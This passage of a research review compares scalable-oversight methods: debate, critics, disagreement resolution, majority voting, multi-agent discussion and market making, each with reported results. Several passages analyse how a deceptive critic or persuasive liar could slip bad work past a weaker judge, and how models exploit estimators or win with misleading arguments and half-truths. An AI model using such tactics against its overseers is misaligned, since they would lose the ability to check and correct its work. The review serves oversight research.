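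The error rates above support this. Qwen3.5-35B made more mistakes after a full debate than the critic had made on its own, 12.1% against 10.7%. Gemini 3 Flash made one mistake fewer than its critic in 120 puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.5 made three fewer in 119. No experiment compared the critic's verdict directly with a full debate, but the verdict would probably have done about as well for much less money. The critique cost about half a cent for Qwen, 7 cents for Gemini and 33 cents for Claude, calculated by subtracting the cost of a verdict from the cost of a critique and a verdict together. That is between a fifth and a twelfth of the price of a full debate.

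This is another form of the stronger-judge baseline and has the same weakness. The critic is a copy of the model whose work it checks, so anything that would lead that model to let bad work through might also affect the critic.

A weaker but trustworthy judge that checks the critic's claims offers some protection against a deceptive critic. To get a good program rejected, the critic has to produce a failing case, which the judge can work through. But to get a bad program accepted, it only has to agree with the proposer, which leaves the judge with no objection to check. The critics in these experiments had no reason to deceive, so the results cannot show how much protection the judge provides. With honest critics, the judge was mostly an added expense.

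### Letting the AIs settle their disagreement

Two AIs that disagree could try to work out which of them is right instead of arguing before a judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed this idea from human mediation. In their protocol, each AI reads the other's argument, identifies the point that the disagreement depends on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, up to five times. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

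The researchers compared this with five rounds of debate in which neither side could change its answer. They used two pairs of AIs and three sets of very difficult multiple-choice questions, and kept only the 620 cases in which one AI started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the AIs they judged. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the question sets and judges.

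| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| First answer of the better AI | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

After five rounds of debate between capable models, the judges did no better on average than chance. They chose between two answers, one of which was always right, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. The judge working alone had to choose from all the options, so comparing its accuracy with that of the debate judges makes debate look much more helpful than it was.

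Double consultancy did better than debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of AIs, questions and judge. Disagreement resolution was the only interactive protocol that generally beat double consultancy, winning in 9 of the 12, although Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally did. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy averaged higher than even disagreement resolution. Seeing the AIs respond to each other seems to have confused these judges more than it helped them. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one.

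The best method overall was to take the better AI's answer and skip the discussion. This requires knowing which AI is better, and here the better AI was identified from the same questions used to score the method. Still, people usually have some idea of which is better from the models' past results. Disagreement resolution beat this simple rule in only 5 of the 12 combinations.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, had almost no influence on how the AIs resolved their disagreements. The AIs reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. So when the final answer was wrong, it was nearly always because the AI that started with the right answer had given it up and the judge had accepted the wrong one.

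Jiang and colleagues see the judge's small role as an advantage because it lets a very weak judge do well. Their results with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 support this. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate, but it scored a few points lower with stronger judges, which could follow the arguments themselves.

As supervision, however, the procedure comes close to blind trust. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest and say that a dishonest one would threaten both protocols similarly. That is doubtful, because an opponent in a debate keeps objecting until the end, whereas in disagreement resolution a persuasive liar can win the opponent over and present the judge with a consensus. With honest AIs, the procedure is a way for two models to pool what they know, much like multi-agent debate. The study did not include the obvious cheaper alternative,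 a majority vote over several answers from each model.

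## Discussion among models against majority voting

In multi-agent debate, models discuss a question before they vote. Skipping the discussion and voting on their first answers takes less compute. Researchers have compared the two methods many times, and when both produced the same number of answers, voting without discussion usually did as well or better.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

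Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any given yes-or-no question correctly, and its errors are independent. The majority of nine answers to the same question is then right 73% of the time.

Majority voting can also lower accuracy when single answers are right 60% of the time on average. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which still averages 60%. With nine votes, the majority is almost always right on the easy half but right only 10% of the time on the hard half, so overall accuracy falls to about 55%. Adding more voters lowers it further, toward 50%, as the vote comes closer to getting every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

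When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can be right even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are spread across the wrong answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. A model that picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time meets this condition. The guarantee applies only when the number of voters exceeds *K*/Δ², where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. This example would need more than 100 voters to meet that requirement, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

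Majority voting therefore fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Discussion is worth its cost only if it corrects some of those answers without making too many correct answers wrong.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, discussion leaves each agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. The belief is a martingale, meaning that it may rise or fall at each step but its expected next value is always its current value, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

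To see how this works, picture an agent's belief as a bag containing three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball for that answer. If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.6, the agent reads a right answer, and its belief rises to 4/6, or about 67%.
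- With probability 0.4, it reads a wrong answer, and its belief falls to 3/6, or 50%.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, exactly where it started.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. If a weaker agent and a stronger one read each other's answers, the weaker agent can expect to improve, but the stronger one can expect to get worse. For example, if agents with beliefs of 60% and 80% (bags of three to two and four to one) read one answer from each other, their expected beliefs become 63% and 77%, and the average stays at 70%.

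This result is about each agent's accuracy, and the vote that follows can become less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion leaves each agent's accuracy at 60% but brings all five to the same answer, the vote is also right only 60% of the time, because the agents are no longer independent.

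Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions, using two small models and nine versions of discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for single answers, 76.9% for a vote on the first answers, and 73.8% for the best version of discussion. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote used five answers, while even the shortest discussions used fifteen. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

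The researchers then tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. When the software locked in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, average accuracy reached 83.6% at best, but this requires knowing the correct answers. More practical rules, which made agents tend to keep or adopt the majority's answer, raised the accuracy of discussion to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

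The theory's agents count each other's answers but ignore the reasons for them. This is an important limitation because the main argument for discussion is that a good reason can change someone's mind.

### When one good argument is enough

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the martingale result with a theorem that Hu and co-workers published in 2025. That theorem gives conditions under which discussion is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers:

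- Some underlying idea, such as a method for solving the problem, determines what an agent says. Once that idea is fixed, neither the question nor the earlier discussion makes any further difference to its next response.
- At least one agent's first response fits the true idea better than it fits any false one. The theorem calls this a correct seed.
- Some milder technical conditions also hold.

For example, suppose four agents answer A and one answers B, which is correct, with a convincing derivation. A majority vote picks A. Suppose also that each response for A is only 1.5 times as likely if A is correct as if B is, while the derivation is ten times as likely if B is correct as if A is. An agent that began undecided and weighed all five responses would favour B by 10 to 1.5⁴, or about two to one.

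The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents use each other's responses. Discussion can beat a vote if models recognise a correct argument even when most of the group disagrees with it, but it can't be expected to do so if they only count how many agents gave each answer.

Real models recognise some correct arguments. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. When the majority was wrong after the first round, teams of copies of one model overturned it 43% of the time, and teams of different models did so 64% of the time. Discussion therefore helped on balance in these experiments. But the same money could have bought more votes, so discussion also has to do better than those extra votes would.

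### Comparisons that voting won or tied

Du and colleagues, who introduced multi-agent debate in 2023, compared a debate among three agents over several rounds with a majority vote among three answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using all 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In their version, the vote used as many answers as the discussion produced.

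| Answers used | Discussion, % correct | Vote, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Discussion scored less than a point higher than a majority vote over three answers, but five points lower than a vote over nine. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap has little bearing on current models.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five published debate methods with a single call in which the model reasoned step by step. Each debate method made about six calls. They tested four models on nine benchmarks, and no method was significantly better than the single call in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

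Their results also help explain why earlier papers were more optimistic. Many compared discussion only with a model that answered directly, a baseline that discussion usually beats. On the MMLU exam questions, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly, 74.7% with Du and colleagues' method, and 80.7% when it reasoned step by step in a single answer.

Discussion did best in mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini, Du and colleagues' discussion method scored higher than step-by-step reasoning on both mathematics benchmarks, although Zhang and colleagues write that it scored lower on all nine benchmarks. On MATH, the harder of the two, it scored 75.4%, compared with 72.9% for step-by-step reasoning and 74.0% for majority voting.

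Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in which discussion and voting used equal numbers of answers, with 23 small models and more than 5,500 runs. Three agents discussed each question for three rounds, while the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. Across four sets of maths and multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 80.4% for single answers, 84.4% for discussion and 84.8% for voting. Voting was significantly better on the commonsense questions and tied with discussion on the other three sets. Discussion took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, almost entirely because the agents had to read each other's answers.

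Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and further rounds added nothing. Giving each agent a personality did not help either. Asking three agents to adopt nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy by four to seven points on the three sets where the models had room to improve.

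### Replacing the other agents' messages

An agent's answer might improve after a discussion simply because the agent had another try. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* by varying what agents read before revising. Teams of ten agents answered a question, revised twice and then voted. Before revising, some agents read the others' answers to the same question, some read answers to unrelated questions, and some saw only their own previous answer. The table gives the percentage of correct team answers.

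| Model and questions | Others' answers | Unrelated answers | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, exams | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

In all six cases, agents that revised alone did better than agents that discussed the question, although the differences for Llama were not significant. Discussion used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Unrelated answers were more useful than relevant ones in five of the six cases. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated answers may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, so they were not pure noise.

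The worst result came from Ministral on maths. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other answers. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53% of the questions, but the team gave it on only 21%.

This is good evidence that discussion can do harm, but the design made useful discussion difficult. Agents saw only about 100 words of each other's reasoning, which may have cut off the step that mattered. The main comparison also left out a plain vote on the ten first answers, so it does not show how much revising alone improved on voting.

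### Comparisons that discussion won

Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods at roughly equal estimated running time on 1,000 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, using Llama 3.1 70B. They also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer a question, then a new layer of copies reads those answers and writes improved ones. This step can repeat before one copy writes the final answer. Each layer reads only the previous layer's answers, so the text does not keep growing as it does in a debate.

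| Method | Best setting | % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | – | 64.3 |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4 |

Debate answered 13 more questions in 1,000 correctly than voting did, but each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The lead for mixture-of-agents is about twice as large and more convincing, partly because the method also did well on a second benchmark. Both leads may be somewhat too high because Wunderlich and colleagues chose each method's best configuration on the same questions they used to score it. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary and voting has only one, so they were more likely to have a configuration that scored well by chance.

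The best method also depended on how much computation was available. With less than about three times the computation of a single answer, voting was best. Mixture-of-agents gained most of its seven points with about five times the computation, and the largest configurations used twenty times. A stronger model gave more accuracy for the computation than any of these methods. No method raised the smaller Llama 3.1 8B above 53%, although some configurations used more computation than one answer from the 70B model, which was right 64.3% of the time.

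Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, used discussion to infer unstated product features, such as the neckline of a dress, from pictures and descriptions. They report that two copies of GPT-4o reached 87.9% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 86.7% for a vote among ten answers. Both methods used ten calls, but the discussion used more tokens because its messages accumulated.

The 87.9% combines the best result for each of five product categories, taken from discussions of two, three and five rounds rather than from five rounds alone. Another table in the same paper gives 86.8% for five rounds, almost the same as the vote, though the category scores in that table average 87.2%. Two rounds scored 87.4% with only four calls, 0.7 points above the ten-call vote. A short discussion may well have helped, but the advantage amounts to about 12 products out of 1,610.

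Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for discussion in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in GPT-4's answers. In their collaborative version, each model adds evidence that the other missed, accepts the other's correct points and says what could be wrong with its own claims. A copy of one of the two models then gives the verdict.

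The verdicts were scored by F2, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to catching every mistake. Over ten runs, collaboration between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.5 or 83.1 out of 100, depending on which model gave the verdict. The better model alone scored 81.0. In a separate comparison at about 14,700 tokens per question, collaboration also beat voting among repeated answers from either model. A vote that pooled answers from both models levelled off at about 82 by 28 calls, still below collaboration.

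This is a fairer test than most because the vote had a large budget and could use both models. But F2 favors systems that report many mistakes. If 60% of the answers contained mistakes, a system that called every answer wrong would get an F2 of 88. In a single run, collaboration between these two models beat the better model alone by 4.1 points in F2 but only 1.4 in F1. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reporting mistakes more often.

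Chen and colleagues also tested a competitive version, in which the models argued for opposite verdicts. It did much worse, scoring as low as 25 when GPT-4o mini faced DeepSeek-R1. They attribute this to competition encouraging models to mislead, and they give a mathematical argument that collaboration is better. But the argument compares the worst possible outcome under competition with the best possible outcome under collaboration, so it doesn't show that collaboration is better in general.

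### Do different models make better teams?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of different models should have more to discuss. Zhang and colleagues found that all five of their methods improved when each agent picked a model at random from a varied set. However, a vote among different models would also benefit, because they make different mistakes.

Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared three rounds of discussion with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same models. Discussion was right 88.4% of the time and voting 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference that also appeared on a second set of questions. Larger teams with four different models did about equally well with either method.

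In 19 cases, discussion raised a team of weak or middling models at least ten points above its best member. Voting raised the same teams further, by an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for discussion. The benefit came from having different models on the team and did not require discussion.

Differences in ability between models can also hurt performance. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, collaborating with the much weaker Mistral Small raised Llama's F2 score by 2.5 points but left GPT-4o mini's score 1.5 points lower than when it worked alone. Wunderlich and colleagues found that three large models together scored 70.1%, while a mixture of three large models and two small ones scored 67.5%.

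### Why the studies disagree

The table collects the comparisons that equalised some kind of budget.

| Study | What the two methods had in common | Discussion, % correct | Vote, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Nine answers | 83.0 | 88.2 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, one model | Nine answers | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, three models | Nine answers | 88.4 | 89.4 |
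| Huang and Caragea, five rounds | Ten calls | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, debate | Similar estimated time | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, mixture-of-agents | Similar estimated time | 71.4 | 68.7 |

One reason for the disagreement is that studies measure the budget in different units. Most of the extra computation in discussion goes into reading, as the worked example on protocol costs showed. Counting answers ignores this reading. Estimating running time includes it but gives it little weight, because a model can read a long text in one pass but has to write its reply one token at a time. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, discussion tied with majority voting when both produced the same number of answers, but it would have clearly lost if both had used the same number of tokens.

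Technical settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In the same experiments, some discussions exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. This alone put discussion 1.8 points behind voting, and the gap disappeared when the researchers enlarged the window. In one extreme case, the larger window raised accuracy from 24% to 82%.

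Voting can suffer from poor settings too. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) found that Ministral solved 90.7% of school maths problems with a single answer but only 74.7% with a vote among three. Each answer in the vote was limited to a third of the single answer's maximum length and generated with a setting that makes the model's output more random. The researchers suspect that the randomness lowered accuracy, but the shorter limit may also have contributed. Anyone who compared discussion only with this vote would have concluded that discussion helped.

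The results also depend on the task. Voting works well on questions with a single short answer, where agents tend to make different mistakes. Discussion can help more when agents can notice different evidence, such as details in a picture or separate faults in an answer, and its best results come from such tasks. But Ferreira and colleagues found that even on written biographies, where each agent could contribute different facts, pooling nine independent attempts produced more accurate claims than discussion (65% compared with 56%).

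Most of this evidence comes from small or old models, and Wunderlich and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. Researchers often choose weaker models deliberately, because the strongest ones leave little room for improvement on these benchmarks. Little is known about how discussion and voting compare on problems that challenge today's best models.

### Discussing only the uncertain questions

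Most questions gain nothing from discussion, so discussing only the uncertain ones could save tokens. In the method by Yoa and colleagues, a leader model first answers alone. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest that it is confident, the process stops. Otherwise a second model challenges the answer, and more models may join if the leader remains unsure. Yoa and colleagues report that the method's accuracy is comparable to that of full discussion and that it uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer.

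They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gain over the leader's own answer is at least

P(leader is unsure) × P(another model has a correct lead) × improvement from seeing that lead.

For example, suppose the leader is unsure about 30% of questions, at least one of the others has a correct lead on half of those, and seeing it raises the leader's accuracy on them by 20 points. The gain is then at least three points. The proof assumes that consulting the others does no harm when none of them has a correct lead. Ministral's tendency to abandon right answers suggests that this assumption can fail. The method also can't help when the leader is confident and wrong.

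Hu and colleagues studied which questions benefit from debate. They had two small models answer 300 questions that required combining several facts, and on each question they compared a vote among three answers with a debate that used seven model calls. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting was right 40.3% of the time and debate 43.7%. Choosing the better method for each question would have given 56.0%, so knowing when to debate could have improved accuracy by as much as 12.3 points over always debating.

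Their best practical rule was to debate only when all three votes differed. This raised accuracy to 45.0%, 1.3 points above always debating. With Ministral, the rule was 1.7 points better than always voting. Neither gain was statistically significant. At their prices, 10,000 questions with Llama would cost about $13 for voting, $32 for debate, and $21 for voting on everything and debating a quarter of the questions. (Their own estimate for the last option is $16, which seems to leave out some of the calls.)

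They conclude that disagreement among the votes shows where debate is safe but not where it is useful. The counts for Llama support the second half of this conclusion:

| First three answers | Questions | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 |
| All different | 74 | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 |

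Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong votes in every group, so disagreement did not help predict where it would succeed. Of the 47 votes it corrected, 31 were on questions where at least two of the three answers agreed. The paper's abstract describes these 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were. A rule that used disagreement to decide when to debate would miss most or all of the 31.

The claim about safety needs qualification. When all three answers differed, debate rarely did harm, mainly because the majority vote was rarely right. With Ministral, debate turned 9 of the 18 correct votes in this group into wrong answers, compared with only about 11% of the correct votes when all three answers agreed. Disagreement is a good reason to try something other than the vote because the vote is probably wrong, even if debate is no less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

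Asking the model to criticize its own answers did not identify the useful cases either. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to give one reason why each unanimous answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right.

### What carries over to oversight

Most of these studies do not include a weaker judge for the models to help. They also assume that every model is trying to find the right answer, so they cannot show what happens when one model tries to mislead the others.

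Taking the majority of several verdicts from a weak judge helps on questions the judge usually gets right, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely where the judge has a consistent misconception. Oversight matters most on questions beyond the judge's ability, and repeated votes are most likely to fail on those questions.

Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the exam questions used by Bertalanič and Fortuna, an average of 90% of the Qwen agents agreed with each other after discussion, but the team was right only 61% of the time. Agents that revised alone agreed less (82%) but were right more often (67%). If the payroll clerk hears that nine out of ten agents approve the program, that is stronger evidence if they reached that view separately. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion would cost almost nothing and would show the clerk how much of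 the agreement is independent.

Unlike a vote, discussion produces an argument the clerk can check. But one written objection is enough for that, and the clerk can get it by asking the lone dissenter for its reasons after the vote, without any discussion among the other nine.

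## Market making

Market making tries to predict where a person's opinion would settle after hearing every objection and reply that might change it. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes training two models for this purpose and keeping only one afterwards. The arguments are needed only during training, so each later answer takes a single model call.

### How the prediction settles

Suppose the question is whether the clerk would finally call the program correct. Training runs as follows:

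1. One model, the market, predicts how likely the clerk is to say yes in the end.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes the argument that would move this prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. The market predicts again, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The clerk reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.
5. The market's reward depends on how close each of its predictions was to the clerk's final probability. The adversary's reward depends on how far each argument moved the prediction.

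For example, the market's prediction starts at 0.40. The adversary's first argument, that the program reproduces last year's payslips exactly, raises it to 0.70. The adversary then argues the other side, that none of those payslips included a night shift, and the prediction falls to 0.62. Its next argument, that the firm rarely schedules night shifts, raises the prediction only to 0.64. If the clerk also ends at 0.64, the market's first prediction was off by 0.24, and training pushes it to start closer next time. A perfectly trained market would predict the clerk's final opinion before the adversary had written any arguments.

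A stable prediction should mean that no remaining argument would change the clerk's mind, because the adversary would have earned a reward for using it. Hubinger compares this to a financial market in which a trader can influence the outcome. Suppose a share pays a dollar if the clerk says yes. At 40 cents a share, $100 buys 250 shares, and an argument that raises the probability of a yes to 0.70 makes them worth $175 on average, a profit of $75. Once the price has reached 62 cents, a trader who spends $100 and raises the probability to 0.64 makes only about $3 on average.

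The adversary must optimize only for its current step. The three moves in the example add up to 0.40, although the prediction ended only 0.24 from where it began. An adversary that optimized for the total could increase it by swinging the prediction back and forth or by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage over debate, because checking that a model does not plan ahead at all should be easier than checking that its plans stop at the end of a debate.

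### Three premises and their problems

The method assumes that the judge responds sensibly to arguments. If a bad argument convinces the judge more than its rebuttal does, the market will learn to predict the judge's mistake. Hubinger accepts that this could happen. One commenter gave the example of a judge estimating the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary claims to have picked two at random, 20 and 30, which would put the total at about 2,500. It actually picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Bowman and colleagues note that market making, like debate, sometimes rewards misleading arguments.

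A true statement can mislead too. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, describe an event with a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, and a further fact brings it back down to 20%. An AI rewarded for its immediate effect does best by revealing only the first fact. Their remedy, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no questions, is to wait until the end and reward each contribution according to everything known by then. If forecasts earn the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and another AI has meanwhile revealed the second fact, the half-truth is worth

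0.2 × log(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ −0.05.

Revealing both facts at the start would have earned about 0.04, so telling the whole truth now earns more than telling the half-truth. Hubinger's market might also limit the harm from a half-truth, since a market that predicts the correction should hardly move when the half-truth appears.

The adversary must also be able to find the best counterargument, which may be long or expensive. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a correct claim has a cheap rebuttal, and answering that rebuttal costs 100 times what the right decision is worth. If the AI expects the rebuttal, it will not make the correct claim.

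The main objection in the comments on Hubinger's proposal was that market making could take many more steps than debate. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a thousand. A debate would need only about ten rounds, because each round halves the disagreement, as in the prime-counting example. In market making, the judge can't rely on an opponent's challenge and would need about a thousand arguments. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market's own predictions for smaller sums, and proved that this works if those predictions are already correct. But an untrained market's errors could support each other. For example, its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2 could rest on its prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa.

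Training may not produce a good adversary either. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied a related game in which one model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information, instead of learning the honest strategies that the theory predicts.

Finally, the method treats a stable prediction as a sign that the judge has heard enough, but it could also mean that the judge has stopped paying attention. One commenter pointed out that if the first argument persuades the judge to ignore everything that follows, the market can predict the outcome perfectly from then on. On some questions, opinion may also take far longer to settle than any training run allows, as in another commenter's example of asking someone in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea.

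A different problem is that a long series of small arguments can make a wrong estimate look stable. Suppose the judge wants to know how many of 1,000 coins landed heads, can look at one at a time, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Each coin the adversary reveals changes the estimate by only half a head, so the estimate looks stable at about 500 from the beginning, even if the true number is 700.

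### One model in both roles

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that open-weight models could play the market and the adversary, but did not train them or test whether the method worked. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho and colleagues measured accuracy, but also did not train the models. They prompted the same model to play both roles, and they call the adversary the trader.

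The market output a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. The trader, which was instructed not to make anything up, then wrote a one-sentence argument to move that number as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three differed by no more than 0.2. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

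| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper reports an average change of −1.0 points for the GPT models on the justice questions, but that average seems to leave out GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.5 points. Llama's average gain of five points on TruthfulQA comes mostly from the 70B model's 17-point gain. The other three Llama models gained one point on average.

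Accuracy improved in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B gained 11 to 18 points on every dataset, while gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B each became less accurate on four of the five. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because small ones cannot use the arguments and very large ones are too confident in their first answers. But the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, improved on all five datasets, so size alone does not explain the results.

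### What the gains leave open

The experiment left out the judge whose opinion the market is supposed to predict, which is the part of Hubinger's proposal that makes it oversight. Instead, the market answered the question directly, and the trader was a copy of the same model. The gains show that some models answer more accurately after reading objections from a copy of themselves, but they don't show that a weaker judge could use the method to supervise a stronger AI.

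The trader's instructions also work against correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether it was morally wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid. The market's prediction is 0.0, meaning zero probability that the action was wrong. The trader must change the prediction and can only raise it, so it has to argue that washing the dishes was wrong.

The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts judgments of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 as stable even though the market's answer has just changed from no to yes and may still be moving. The example that ended at 0.64 would also have stopped there, after four judgments.

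Each question took at least three judgments and two arguments, and could take ten judgments and nine arguments. The baseline was a single judgment, so the market had between 5 and 19 times as many calls. Two controls would show whether the arguments were worth this extra computation:

- a majority vote among the model's independent first answers, with the same number of tokens;
- the same number of revisions by the market, without any arguments from the trader.

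There would be no reason to run the market for accuracy if the vote were just as accurate. If the revisions did as well as the market, the benefit would have come from reconsidering the question, not from the arguments.

Either result is possible. Revising alone worked better than discussion in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments. But in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that three rounds of self-revision reduced a single agent's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 76.4% to 67.2%. If revision similarly reduced accuracy in the market-making experiment, the table understates how much the trader's arguments helped.

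Gho and colleagues also write that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They do not describe the debate protocol, say who judged, or give the scores and number of questions behind this figure. "Up to" also suggests that it is the best of several comparisons. In their conclusion, they claim only that market making did as well as debate or better overall, and they add that debate sometimes produced larger gains over its baseline, so the two methods may have started from different baselines. Until the details are available, the 8% is not useful evidence for choosing market making over debate.

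### Betting markets and other incentive schemes

No one appears to have published a test of Hubinger's method with a weaker judge, or against a majority vote at equal cost. The closest later experiments use other kinds of markets and incentives.

Begin and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to bet on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. Buying shares in an answer raised its price, and agents that bet well had more money for later questions. Markets of 5 to 40 honest agents were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, while one agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. These differences are within the margin of error, so the market may not have lowered accuracy, but adding agents did not improve it.

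The reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If *N* agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of additional copies would raise that above 1.43. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. A majority vote suffers from the same overlap, and the experiment did not include one, so it cannot show which method copes better.

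When one of the ten agents had instructions to mislead the others, a discussion among the agents was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%, even though the discussion took 20 calls per question and the market took 30. The market did better only when most of the agents were misleading. With nine misleading agents out of ten, it was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% for discussion.

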